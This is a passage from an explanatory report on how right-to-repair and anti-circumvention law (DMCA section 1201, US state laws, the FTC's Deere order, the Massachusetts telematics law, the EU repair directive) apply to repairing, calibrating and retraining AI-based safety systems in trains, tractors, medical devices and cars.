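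Newag sued SPS and the three researchers in the District Court of Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, Krechetov and Savenkova reported in July 2024 in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. SPS was then preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the trains' time out of service, and the competition authority and prosecutors had taken up the case. The copyright trial opened on 28 August 2024, with Newag seeking almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million), according to Woźniak. The copyright claim concerns what the researchers did with Newag's software, so a court could decide it without ruling on who wrote the locking code.

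Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice may help the researchers. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* cites a judgment against Sony that let other companies sell add-ons which interfered with a game's code as it ran. iFixit, which campaigns for repair rights, concedes that the court has been less clear about altering the software itself, though this matters less if the researchers altered nothing.

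If the researchers are right about the code, signing would not have protected the operator, because the locking conditions would have been in software Newag had approved. SPS learned why the trains had stopped only because someone outside Newag read that software.

### The American ban and its exemptions

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed the act in 1998 out of concern about digital piracy, but because software can be copyrighted, the ban also covers the locks on tractors and scanners. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a legal guide, notes that whether someone bypassed a lock is a separate question from whether they copied or modified what was behind it. The ban also applies regardless of how dangerous the bypass is, so an owner who bypasses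 a lock to read a fault code is treated the same as one who does it to switch off emergency braking.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular classes of work, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. The evidence must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The resulting exemptions differ in what they allow:

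- For cars, boats and farm machinery, the exemption covers diagnosis, repair and modification, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* sets out.
- For medical devices, it covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair, and only where bypassing the lock is a necessary step.
- For factory robots there is no equivalent. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered a class for commercial industrial equipment, but the exemption that followed was for food-preparation machines in shops and restaurants.

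Someone who bypasses a car's lock to retrain its braking model can therefore rely on the exemption even if retraining counts as modification, but someone who does the same to a hospital's sepsis monitor would have to argue that retraining is repair. An exemption lifts only the ban in section 1201, so the safety rules for vehicles and medical devices still apply.

In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official, Suzy Wilson, who said the decision was not a judgement on the research, which fell outside the scope of section 1201. The Office intends to renew the existing exemption for good-faith security research. But someone testing whether an update has made a locked model miss more pedestrians is looking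 for a safety fault rather than a security vulnerability, and might have to rely on the vehicle exemption.

Section 1201 also bans making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying tools designed mainly for bypassing locks. The Librarian's exemptions do not lift this ban, so an owner may have permission to bypass a lock but no lawful way to buy the tool for it.

Few owners can write such a tool, and a workshop that writes one cannot spread the cost by selling it. Suppose the tool costs $200,000 to develop. A workshop that uses it for 50 repairs a year would have to charge $4,000 per repair to recover the cost in one year. If 1,000 such workshops shared the tool, the cost would be $4 per repair. The ban on supply covers services as well as devices, so even a workshop that uses its own tool on customers' machines takes some legal risk.

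### The device makers' challenge

Independent service companies asked for the medical device exemption in the round that began in 2020, and the Librarian granted it in October 2021. Two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), sued four months later. A district court dismissed the case in 2023, but an appeals court revived it in June 2024, holding that courts can review these exemptions in the same way as other copyright rules. The district court then upheld the exemption in July 2025, and the appeals court agreed on 1 September 2026 in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026, available from LAW.co).

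In public, the associations stressed safety. When the court revived the case, AdvaMed said its lawsuit would prevent "unauthorized and unregulated repair companies" from hacking into life-saving devices. The court, however, had to decide whether the Librarian of Congress could reasonably find that repair is fair use, which copyright law allows without the copyright owner's permission.

American law lists four factors for fair use. The first is the purpose of the use. The Librarian had found that repairers use a device's operating software for a new purpose, to make a broken device work again, and that they charge for labour rather than for copies. The court rejected the associations' comparison to selling tickets for an illegally downloaded film, because someone who shows such a film sells the work itself and restores nothing. The second factor, the nature of the work, favoured repair because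 the software is functional rather than expressive. The third, the amount of the work used, counted for little because a repairer may need the whole program.

The fourth factor is harm to the market for the work. Independent repair may well take income from manufacturers' service departments, but the court held that this is not the kind of harm copyright normally prevents. The software comes with the device, and repairers don't sell it or keep copies to use on other machines.

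The associations' case depended largely on the claim that devices contain two kinds of software, one for treating patients and one for servicing the machine. If so, an outsider who runs the servicing software is using it for its original purpose, and may be avoiding payment for something the manufacturer sells separately. The court found that the associations had given the Copyright Office no real evidence of this. One of them had told the Office that imaging software has no market apart from the devices. The ruling therefore establishes only that the Librarian's decision was reasonable on the evidence available, not that all repair is fair use.

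The associations soon had a chance to supply what was missing, because the Office had opened its next round in June 2026 and was taking comments on renewals until 28 September, four weeks after the ruling. Gayed reports that AdvaMed submitted sworn declarations from device company executives, who described servicing software and operating software as different works behind different locks. Philips also objected, and so did the trade bodies for films, recorded music and video games, which are presumably more concerned with the law on locks than with scanners.

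The U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the medical one (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It plans to renew the vehicle exemption despite carmakers' concerns. It will treat the medical exemption as a new request, with supporters' evidence due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The current medical exemption remains in force until October 2027. If the Office accepts that servicing software is a separate work from operating software, it could keep the exemption for operating software but drop it for diagnostic programs, which repairers often need more.

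### What an opened lock gives an attacker

Makers have a strong security argument against giving every repairer the same secret. Suppose a carmaker sells 5,000 repair tools that all contain one master key, and each tool has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it each year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Anyone who obtained the key could use it on every car that accepts it, and the maker would have to replace it in all the cars and tools.

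The damage would depend on what the key unlocks. An attacker with access to stored data might learn where a car has been. One who can send commands might spoil a camera's calibration, and one who can install software could make changes that persist after they disconnect. An attacker who needs the diagnostic socket must visit each car, but one who can send commands over the mobile network might reach thousands at once.

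Morales argues that unauthorised access to repair software can introduce weaknesses across a whole system. She notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and industry bodies increasingly recommend building cybersecurity into repair, and she takes this as support for limiting access. Their advice supports controlling access, but not necessarily reserving it for dealers, who can also lose the repair tools they use.

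Section 1201 probably adds little protection against serious attackers, since copyright law is unlikely to deter someone willing to crash strangers' cars. It may keep ready-made bypass tools off the open market, where thieves could buy them, but it may also discourage outsiders from looking for faults. Newag's complaint about published hacking instructions has some merit, because publication can make an attack easier. But if a public talk is enough to endanger trains, their controllers were already poorly protected.

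Engineers can avoid the master key by giving each tool its own key. When a technician connects the tool, the car sends it a random number. The tool signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature and a certificate, which is a signed statement of who holds the tool and which commands they may use. The car checks both before it accepts a command. Because the number changes each time, an eavesdropper cannot replay an earlier session. In the example above, about five tools would still leak their keys each year, and each leaked key could open many cars for a time, but the issuer could cancel those five certificates without affecting the others. Short expiry dates would limit the damage in cars that are rarely online. The car could also refuse risky commands unless it is parked and someone inside presses a button.

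This arrangement suits calibration and parts replacement, which use the maker's own software. An outsider can install a patch or retrained weights only if the product accepts a signature other than the maker's. A maker could let owners add their own keys, but only in person at the machine, which would keep a permanent record of the change. A thief who stole an owner's key could then alter only the machine it was added to. This protects owners from strangers, but an owner could still endanger pedestrians by installing a bad braking model.

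If the maker issues the certificates, it can still refuse independent repairers or charge them what it likes. An independent issuer would remove that conflict of interest but would need funding and would become a target for attackers. For software that affects braking or other safety behaviour, a product could require signatures from more than one approver, so neither the maker nor the repairer could authorise a change alone.

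## What right-to-repair law opens and what it leaves closed

Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to supply items such as manuals, spare cameras and calibration tools. An exemption from section 1201 does not, though it may let an owner bypass a lock. In the United States, most right-to-repair laws are state laws, and most exclude the products whose failure is most likely to injure someone.

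### Thirteen states

By July 2026, 13 states had passed a right-to-repair law of some kind, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's survey. Typically, a manufacturer must offer owners and independent repairers the parts, tools and documentation it gives its authorised repairers, on "fair and reasonable terms". Texas and Maryland, for example, tie those terms to what authorised repairers get. The laws cover four groups of products:

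| Products | States |
|---|---|
| Consumer electronics and similar digital equipment | California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Texas, Washington |
| Powered wheelchairs and other mobility devices | Colorado, Maryland, Nevada, Washington |
| Cars | Maine, Massachusetts |
| Farm equipment | Colorado |

Exemptions make the laws in the first row narrower than they can look. Minnesota's covers any hardware that needs digital electronics to function, but exempts cars, medical equipment and farm equipment. It also exempts tools and parts whose disclosure would compromise cybersecurity. Colorado, Kansas, New York and Oregon exempt motor vehicles and most or all medical devices. Oregon and Washington have banned parts pairing, but both exempt cars.

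Powered wheelchairs are the main safety-critical product that these laws open to independent repair. A badly repaired chair can injure its user, but a user whose chair has broken down may be unable to leave home until someone fixes it. Maryland requires makers to provide free repair software that works without an internet connection or the maker's authorisation. Makers there must also disclose a trade secret if a repair depends on it. Nevada lets makers offer training to independent repairers but forbids them to require it. Washington requires independent repairers to tell customers that the maker has not authorised them. None of the conditions Faegre Drinker describes requires anyone to test the chair after the repair.

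In most of these states, only the attorney general can enforce the newer laws. Penalties range from $500 per violation in New York to as much as $25,000 in Minnesota. Kansas, whose law takes effect in July 2027, allows only court orders to comply. In Techdirt's *'Right To Repair' State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026), Karl Bode wrote that he had yet to see any state enforce one. His list omits five of the 13 states, and he could have missed a case that ended quietly, but Faegre Drinker's fuller survey describes no enforcement case either. In 2026, legislators in 22 states introduced more than 50 new repair bills.

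### Repair and modification in Texas

The Texas law, in force since September 2026, defines modification as well as repair, which helps show the limits of this approach. *Diagnosis, Maintenance, and Repair of Certain Digital Electronic Equipment* (2025), a chapter of the state's Business and Commerce Code, defines repair as any act necessary to restore equipment to full working order, excluding changes after sale that alter what the equipment was originally intended to do. It defines modification as any alteration that is neither repair nor maintenance. Manufacturers must supply tools for repair, including software that calibrates a product or pairs a part with it. The law does not forbid modification, but manufacturers need not supply anything for it.

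Suppose a household buys a robot lawnmower that uses a camera to stop for children and pets. The law probably covers it, since it applies to products sold to consumers with a wholesale price of at least $50. An independent repairer who replaced the camera could ask for the tool that calibrates it. Retraining the model to make the mower stop for hedgehogs, which its maker never promised, would be modification.

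The case is harder if the only camera still on sale produces slightly different images and the mower starts to miss pets. Retraining the model for the new camera might then be the only way to restore full working order, in which case it would count as repair. The repairer would still probably get nothing useful, because the maker need not provide source code, a tool that overrides a security lock, or any tool that it keeps from its authorised repairers, including when it does the work only in-house. Makers usually retrain their models themselves, so there may be no dealer's tool to share.

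Few safety-critical products get even this far:

- The law excludes medical devices found in a medical setting, such as a hospital's sepsis monitor. It also excludes those "offered for purchase or prescribed by a health care provider". A blood pressure monitor from a supermarket may fall outside these words, depending on how a court reads them.
- It exempts a carmaker that complies with an industry-recognised agreement on repair. A carmaker that broke such an agreement would lose the exemption.
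- Makers of farm equipment have the same conditional exemption.
- It excludes heavy equipment, which includes industrial equipment and so probably most factory robots, as well as aircraft and trains.

For products the law does not exclude, a manufacturer may withhold tools if the equipment is critical to someone's life or health, or if the repair could endanger them. It must give the customer or whoever enforces the law physical evidence of the threat. This requirement is sensible, but the law does not explain what would count as physical evidence that a software repair is dangerous. The outright exclusions require no evidence. A manufacturer can also avoid supplying tools by refunding the original buyer's purchase price, but this leaves the owner without a working machine if nobody else sells a suitable one.

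### What the Federal Trade Commission made of safety claims

In *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, examined manufacturers' reasons for restricting repair. According to Faegre Drinker's summary, the FTC recognised the importance of intellectual property but found many of the other reasons less persuasive. On safety, the FTC found that manufacturers had given no factual support for their claim that authorised repairers take more care than independent ones.

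The finding weakens the safety argument for restricting independent repair, though it does not establish that independent repairs are equally safe. It has little bearing on retraining, because it compares two groups doing similar repairs, and dealers do not normally retrain models.

In 2022 the FTC settled with Harley-Davidson, Westinghouse and the grill maker Weber over warranty terms that discouraged outside repair. Its largest repair case, against the tractor maker Deere, concerns software.

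### The case against Deere

Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its farm machines, according to a lawsuit that the FTC and several states filed in January 2025. Only its dealers had the full version. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that farmers and independent repairers could buy a weaker version, which could not reprogram the small computers that control the machine's engine and other systems. The plaintiffs alleged that farmers therefore paid more for repairs and waited longer for them, including during planting and harvest.

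Deere argued that it could not have monopolised repairs because its dealers carry them out. In June 2025, Judge Iain Johnston allowed the case to continue because Deere decides who gets the repair tool and therefore who can compete. He relied on the *Kodak* decision and noted that a farmer who knew of the restrictions when buying a tractor might still not foresee what they would cost over its life.

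Voluntary agreements had not solved the problem. In 2023, farm and repair groups signed memorandums with four large equipment makers, promising in return not to support stricter laws. 404 Media reports that the tools and parts Deere had promised were often unavailable, worse than those dealers had, or unreasonably expensive, and that the agreements had few or no means of enforcement. The Texas exemption for farm equipment makers therefore looks generous, because it depends on compliance with such agreements.

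On 8 July 2026 the parties filed a settlement in which Deere admits no wrongdoing. Under *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Deere must give owners and independent repairers resources equivalent to those it gives its dealers. They include the ability to:

- read and clear fault codes, and search Deere's solutions to known problems
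- disable or reset any electronic lock, where diagnosis, maintenance or repair calls for it
- calibrate all the machine's settings to factory specifications
- replace controllers, and program, reprogram or reinstall their software
- reprogram and diagnose machines offline, from 31 December 2026.

The second and last of these go beyond the Texas law, which lets manufacturers withhold tools for resetting security locks and lets them require an internet connection. The order also lets outsiders override a protective function. When a tractor's exhaust treatment fails, the machine may cut its own power to limit pollution, and a repairer will be able to restore full operation in connection with the repair. Someone could misuse the override without repairing anything, and that risk would be more serious if the function stopped the tractor to protect people.

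Deere may charge for these resources on fair and reasonable terms. The order sets no maximum price, but one of the seven factors for judging those terms is whether owners and independent repairers can afford the resources. For cars, Wiens and colleagues want a fixed limit of $100 a month or $1,000 a year. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but Deere's terms can reflect what each tool costs to provide.

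Deere must also share future repair tools once more than half its US dealer locations have them. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC's chairman explains that by then a tool is past the pilot stage and likely to affect competition. One exception covers engines from a supplier, "Company A", that Deere uses in a few models. Deere needs the supplier's approval to release some functions for those engines, and has promised only its best efforts to get it. The same problem could arise when a tractor maker buys a vision model from another company.

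The order lasts ten years from the day the court enters it, and the plaintiffs can ask for an extension if Deere violates it. The FTC notes that the order has the force of law only once the judge signs it. The judge had not signed the copy filed on 8 July, and the FTC's case page listed the matter as pending that month. The National Agricultural Law Center also says the court has yet to give final approval. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime.

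A proposed $99 million settlement of a separate class action by farmers would compensate them for past repairs. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) warns that lawyers' fees could take up to $45 million and litigation expenses another $6 million. That would leave $48 million for more than 200,000 class members, or less than $240 each on average if all claimed. Farm Action, which campaigns for farmers, considers the deal inadequate. Claims are due by 31 December 2026.

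### Retraining a tractor under the order

The Deere order covers any agricultural machine that depends on digital electronics, so it would cover an autonomous tractor. Beyond the listed functions, Deere must provide whatever the machine needs to operate "in fully functional condition in accordance with factory specifications".

Suppose such a tractor stops whenever its model detects a person ahead, but on one farm it also stops 20 times a day for dust clouds. The farmer could hire an independent repairer to read the fault codes, calibrate the cameras and reinstall Deere's software, probably including the model. If the tractor still stopped for dust, it might be working as Deere designed it. In that case, the farmer would have no claim to a tool for retraining the model, because the tractor would already meet its factory specifications.

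The farmer would have a better argument if the specifications included a limit on false stops and the tractor exceeded it, because retraining could then be necessary to meet them. But the order does not define factory specifications, and Deere could respond by supplying a corrected model of its own. The order does not expressly require Deere to release training data or to sign weights that someone else has trained. Its provision on locks covers only diagnosis, maintenance and repair, so an outsider would still have to show that installing those weights counts as one of these.

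This limit has some safety value. A model retrained to ignore dust might also ignore a person standing in it, and the farmer might not find out until the tractor failed to stop. But the limit also applies to changes that an expert has tested thoroughly, so the farmer has to wait until Deere decides to fix the dust problem.

This could change if Deere gave its dealers a tool for adapting models to local conditions. Deere would have to share the tool if it did essentially the same job as existing repair tools or if tractors needed it to meet factory specifications. A tool that only improved performance might meet neither test. But if Deere gives most dealer locations a new repair tool and doesn't plan an equivalent for outsiders, it must tell the FTC within ten days and explain why. The FTC could then challenge Deere's view of what counts as repair.

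### Wireless data in Massachusetts

In November 2020, Massachusetts voters broadened the state's law on access to car diagnostics to cover telematics, the equipment that lets a car exchange data over the mobile network. From model year 2022, a car with telematics must have "an inter-operable, standardized and open access platform", according to the law firm Seyfarth. With the owner's permission, an independent repairer can use the platform to read the data and send the commands that a repair requires. Access to the car's diagnostic system must not require the maker's authorisation, unless a body independent of the manufacturers runs one authorisation system for all makes. Such a system resembles the arrangement in which an independent issuer gives each repair tool its own certificate.

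The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, sued before the end of 2020. It argued that no such platform existed and that carmakers could not open their cars in this way while meeting federal safety law. The state replied that they could comply by switching telematics off. The Massachusetts Attorney General pointed out in *Attorney General's Supplemental Brief on Post-Trial Evidence* (2022) that Subaru and Kia were already doing this in their newer cars. That helped the state's case, but it was presumably not what most voters wanted, since independent garages gain nothing from telematics that is switched off.

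The state did not enforce the law while the case continued. In March 2023 the attorney general announced that enforcement would begin on 1 June, according to *Defendant's Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Emergency Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2023). Later in June, NHTSA told carmakers that federal safety law overrode the Massachusetts law. It feared that someone with open remote access could operate a car's steering, accelerator or brakes. But in August it accepted that carmakers could comply by giving repairers access over a short-range link such as Bluetooth, because an attacker would then have to be near each car.

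In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the carmakers' case. MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025) reports that the court found the Alliance lacked standing to sue and had not shown that the law obstructed federal aims. According to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*, the decision rested on a limited reading of what the law requires. It therefore did not establish that carmakers could safely give every repairer full remote access. The Alliance told WBUR (2025) that the ruling could create security risks for drivers.

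The appeal judges were more sympathetic to the carmakers at a hearing on 3 February 2026 (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). One said she was "troubled" that compliance might mean disabling telematics, and others noted that NHTSA considers telematics potentially important to safety. Their concern was reasonable because some cars use the same link to call for help after a crash. A repair law that led makers to switch it off could remove a safety behaviour even if no one changed an AI model.

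The judges suggested mediation to find a technical solution. The attorney general refused three weeks later, saying she could not amend the law and that mediation would only cause delay. The court had still not ruled by 24 August 2026, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026).

Maine's voters passed a similar law in 2023, and the Alliance is challenging that one too. In April 2026 the state amended it, largely keeping the duty to share wireless data but giving carmakers until 1 September 2027 to provide a standard platform. The amendment also created a commission to oversee compliance. The extra time addresses the carmakers' complaint that the platform does not exist, but the platform still has to be built.

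Even if both laws survive, they mainly concern data and commands for maintenance, diagnosis and repair. An independent garage might be able to read a camera's fault report in a car's wireless data and start a calibration. Neither law clearly requires a carmaker to accept a third party's braking model.

### The federal bill and its narrower replacement

As introduced in February 2025, the REPAIR Act, H.R. 1566, would have required carmakers nationwide to give owners and their chosen repairers the data their cars generate, in the same manner and at the same cost as dealers get it. If a car sends data wirelessly, the owner would have had wireless access too.

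In May 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a reduced version into a larger bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, H.R. 7389. Bigelow and Wilson report that this version leaves out the provisions on telematics and wireless data. The remaining provisions would turn existing industry agreements into law and let the FTC enforce them. In the main agreement, from 2014, carmakers promised independent repairers the diagnostic and repair information that dealers receive.

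The narrower text avoids most of the danger of remote commands, and the FTC's involvement would fix a weakness of voluntary agreements. But the text may do little about price or convenience. The 2014 agreement was already in place when most of the mechanics surveyed by Wiens and colleagues reported turning away work because they lacked software. As of late August 2026, the bill had got no further than the committee's approval, and Bigelow and Wilson doubted whether it would find enough support before the congressional session ended.

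### The European directive

The EU's repair directive, 2024/1799, requires manufacturers to repair a product themselves when a consumer asks, not only to help others repair it. They must do so free or for a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee has expired. They also may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair without a legitimate and objective reason, which can include protecting intellectual property. Member states had to apply these rules from 31 July 2026.

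The duty to repair covers a list of products for which the EU already has repairability requirements. The list includes washing machines, dishwashers, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners, televisions, phones, tablets, servers, welding equipment and products with e-bike batteries. Cars, tractors, medical devices and factory robots are not on the list, although separate EU rules give independent repairers access to repair information for cars and tractors. Anyone who goes further than repairing a product and changes it may face the EU's rules on substantial modification.

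For a faulty model, requiring the maker to repair it works better than giving owners and independent repairers the same access as dealers. If an autonomous tractor's model stopped recognising people after a camera replacement, the maker would have the training data and tests needed to correct it, while a dealer might have neither. But this duty does not help owners once the maker has gone out of business, and they still cannot choose who does the work that only the maker can do.

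### From diagnosis to retraining

The Deere order and the Texas law together show how far current repair law covers the tasks of servicing an AI system. The Texas column applies only to the few products the law covers.

| Work | Texas law | Deere order |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Yes | Yes |
| Replace a part | Yes, but the maker may require remote authorisation | Yes, including pairing |
| Calibrate | Yes | Yes, to factory specifications |
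| Reinstall the maker's software | Where a repair needs it and authorised repairers have the tool | Yes |
| Patch code | Only with the maker's patches, where a repair needs them | Only with Deere's patches |
| Retrain the model | Almost never | No, unless factory specifications require it |
| Replace the model | Only with the maker's replacement, where a repair needs it | Only with Deere's replacement |

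The Massachusetts law covers diagnosis, calibration and other commands needed for repair. H.R. 7389 would secure access to the information and tools that dealers have. The EU directive could require a maker to correct its own model, except in cars and tractors. None of them gives an independent repairer a practical right to obtain a model's training data, retrain the model and have the product accept the new weights.

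## Cars: calibrating, disabling and replacing driver assistance

Independent garages rarely work on a car's AI model, but they move cameras and radar sensors every day. Replacing a windscreen, repairing a bumper or changing the suspension can shift a sensor by a degree or so, and the garage then has to calibrate it.

### How calibration works

For a static calibration, the technician parks the car on a level floor and sets up a printed target at a distance and height that the carmaker specifies. The software compares where the target's pattern appears in the camera's image with where it should appear, and stores the difference as a correction. For radar, the technician uses a metal reflector instead of a printed target, and on some cars turns an adjusting screw until the echo comes from the right direction.

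For a dynamic calibration, the technician drives at a set speed on a well-marked road while the software compares lane lines and passing objects with the car's direction of travel. Rain, traffic or worn lane markings can interrupt the process. Some cars need both a static and a dynamic calibration. In a static calibration, the technician positions a target using a tape measure, and placing it 3.5 centimetres too far to one side at a distance of two metres causes an error of one degree.

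A camera turned sideways by one degree misplaces an object 50 metres ahead by about 0.87 metres (50 × tan 1°), and the error grows with distance. A typical American motorway lane is 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.9 metres, which leaves 0.9 metres on each side of a centred car. The software could therefore place a car in the next lane partly in the lane its own car is using, or place a car in that lane partly in the next.

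A tilt up or down can be more harmful. Suppose the software judges distance by how far below the horizon a car's tyres meet the road. From a camera 1.3 metres up, tyres 50 metres away appear about 1.5 degrees below the horizon. If the camera points one degree too low, they appear only 0.5 degrees below it, and the software calculates a distance of about 152 metres. If the camera points one degree too high, it calculates 30 metres. Overestimating the distance delays braking, and underestimating it causes false alarms. Real systems also use radar, the apparent size of objects and corrections learned on the road, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the errors expected in practice.

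Test results are consistent with the geometry, but the evidence is limited. In the Honda test that I-CAR describes, a one-degree misalignment delayed braking. *Assessing Technician Capacity for ADAS Services in the Collision Repair Industry* (Wang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) mentions studies in which misaligned sensors impaired emergency braking and pedestrian detection, but its source for them is a white paper from a company that sells test equipment.

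### What owners reported after repairs

The most detailed evidence on how these repairs turn out comes from car owners. *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 500 Americans about repairs to front crash prevention (359 owners), blind spot detection (317) and driver assistance cameras (348), with some owners counted in more than one group. Among those whose features needed calibration after a crash or windscreen damage, about half said problems persisted after the repair.

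Owners reported more problems after using independent repairers than after using dealers, although both calibrated at similar rates. For front crash prevention, 70% reported problems after using an independent repairer and 46% after using a dealer, according to Autobody News' *IIHS Research Scientist*, an interview with Alexandra Mueller, who designed the survey. It is unclear from the article whether the gap was as wide for the other two features.

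A survey of owners cannot show what caused the 24-point gap between dealers and independents, because they may get different jobs. Carmakers send recall work to their dealers, and IIHS found that fewer than half of owners had trouble after recalls and similar repairs, compared with about two-thirds after a windscreen replacement and nearly three-quarters after a crash. Suppose that dealers and independents are equally good, and that 70% of damage repairs and 40% of other repairs lead to problems at both. If damage accounts for 90% of the independents' jobs and 30% of the dealers', owners will report problems after 67% of independent repairs and 49% of dealer repairs, an 18-point gap. The real mix of jobs may be less uneven, but it could easily explain some of the 24-point gap.

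The survey's results on calibration are also hard to interpret. Owners whose repair included calibration reported more trouble than those whose repair did not, but technicians are more likely to calibrate after serious damage or when a feature is already malfunctioning. Mueller also told Autobody News that the survey had no question about what the problems were. Some may have been failures to brake and others only irritating false alarms. Owners also can't report a slightly misaligned camera if it shows no sign of a fault, so the survey probably misses some of the most dangerous repairs.

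Insurance claims are somewhat reassuring about how these systems perform as cars age. An affiliate of IIHS found that Subaru's and Honda's systems reduced claims by about as much in cars more than five years old as in newer ones. But most owners the institute contacted had never needed these features repaired, so the claims come mainly from cars whose sensors have not been moved.

### What the shops have

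In a survey by Wang and colleagues, led from the University of North Florida, interviewers telephoned shops from a random list of 5,000 collision repair businesses and obtained 304 usable responses. Only 38 shops calibrated driver assistance systems in-house, while 197 hired an outside firm. Just 72 had a technician with any training in these systems, and 42 had one trained by a carmaker. When asked whether one technician could realistically service the systems on 30 brands of car, 213 shops said no.

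Other surveys give very different numbers. FenderBender's *Revv Report Finds Only 21% of Shops Have Optimized Calibration Processes* describes a survey of 300 shops in which 86% did at least some calibration in-house. Revv sells calibration software, and the 86% would include a shop that calibrates one brand and sends out the rest. In Ratchet+Wrench's *The State of the Market* (2026), which covers general repair shops, 18% offered calibration.

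A customer who chooses a body shop is therefore often also choosing an unknown calibration firm. Wang and colleagues warn that such firms follow no consistent standard, but they could not measure the accuracy of anyone's calibrations in six-minute interviews. Their sample also includes 33 dealership body shops, so their findings are not only about independent shops.

Campaigners emphasise the tools that carmakers withhold or overprice. Wiens and colleagues report that most of the shops they surveyed lack the brand-specific equipment that driver assistance sensors need. TechSpot's *Tech-packed cars are driving up repair bills and insurance costs* (2026) retells one of their cases, in which the owner of a Ford pickup replaced a faulty anti-lock brake module and bought Ford's diagnostic software. The software required professional security credentials to reset the anti-theft system. With the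 new part installed, the truck would either fail to start or cut out when the owner put it into drive.

The Auto Care Association makes a similar complaint. In *Testimony of Bill Hanvey* (2026), its president told a congressional subcommittee that shops send one to five vehicles back to dealers each month because they can't get repair data. That figure seems to come from the association's *84% of Independent Repair Shops View Vehicle Data Access as Top Issue* (2024), a survey of 407 people at independent shops. The survey measures work that shops gave up, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the work they kept.

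### Less safe, or denied the means?

A carmaker can read the gap between dealers and independents as evidence that independents are less safe, while a campaigner can read it as evidence that carmakers deny them what they need for safe repairs. Lack of access does not seem to be the whole problem, since 46% of dealers' customers reported trouble with front crash prevention even though dealers have the carmaker's tools, software and training. If lack of skill were the whole problem, independents with the right equipment should do as badly as those without it, but none of these surveys compared the two. The similar calibration rates are some evidence that independents don't simply skip the job, provided that owners knew whether anyone had done it.

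Much of what small shops lack is also outside a carmaker's control. A carmaker can supply or withhold procedures, credentials and software, but it cannot give a five-person garage a large, level bay, and no repair law will give one technician time to learn 30 brands. Wang and colleagues cite figures from the motoring organisation AAA in which driver assistance accounts for more than a third of the bill for common collision repairs on many recent cars. This cost gives shops and insurers a reason to skimp on the work even when the tools are available.

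The evidence seems to fit a mix of both explanations, but neither is established. A better study would collect cars from dealers and independents after the same repair, measure their sensor angles and drive them at a dummy car. For now, the surveys support checking every calibration more strongly than reserving the work for dealers, whose own results are not good enough to go unchecked.

### Disabling a safety system

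IIHS warns that unreliable repairs may lead some drivers to switch a feature off. US law does little to stop them. The make-inoperative rule (49 U.S.C. § 30122) applies only to manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses. It forbids them to knowingly disable safety equipment that a carmaker installed to comply with a federal safety standard. They may switch equipment off for testing during a repair, or if they reasonably believe that nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is off.

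The rule does not bind owners. For example, federal standards require a rear-view camera in new cars, so a garage may not knowingly disconnect one, but the rule does not stop an owner from doing so. State law may forbid it, but states differ in what they require and many do not inspect cars regularly.

The rule also has gaps in its coverage of garages. Carmakers have so far fitted automatic emergency braking voluntarily, so a garage that disables it is not disabling equipment that a standard required. The rule does not clearly cover careless calibration either, because the technician does not know that the braking has stopped working properly. NHTSA has long interpreted the rule as banning new damage without requiring a garage to repair what a crash has already broken.

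A federal standard will close part of this gap by requiring emergency braking in new cars and light trucks from about 2029. *TIA Seeks AEB Answers on Custom Tire Fitments* (Welch, 2026) reports that NHTSA has proposed a two-year delay, which the Tire Industry Association supports. The association also plans to ask how the standard applies to tyre and repair shops. Larger tyres can affect how the sensors perform, so a shop that fits them knowing this might be disabling required equipment.

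Some products are made to defeat driver monitoring, the part of a driver assistance system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The make-inoperative rule does not cover owners who use them, so NHTSA has acted against a seller, ordering a company in 2018 to stop marketing a device that suppressed Tesla's warnings to hold the wheel. Such an order can remove a product from sale, but it does not affect devices that owners already have.

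### The ADAS Functionality and Integrity Act

The make-inoperative rule bars a garage from disabling required equipment but doesn't specify how far it can raise a truck's suspension before the braking suffers. Many carmakers say nobody should calibrate a car with altered ride height, according to Autobody News' *Federal ADAS Bill Aims to Close the Modified Vehicle Gap* (2025). One calibration firm in the article estimates that 2–5% of the cars it sees are modified, and it tries to return them to their proper height before calibrating them. Other firms refuse the job, and the car may then go back on the road uncalibrated.

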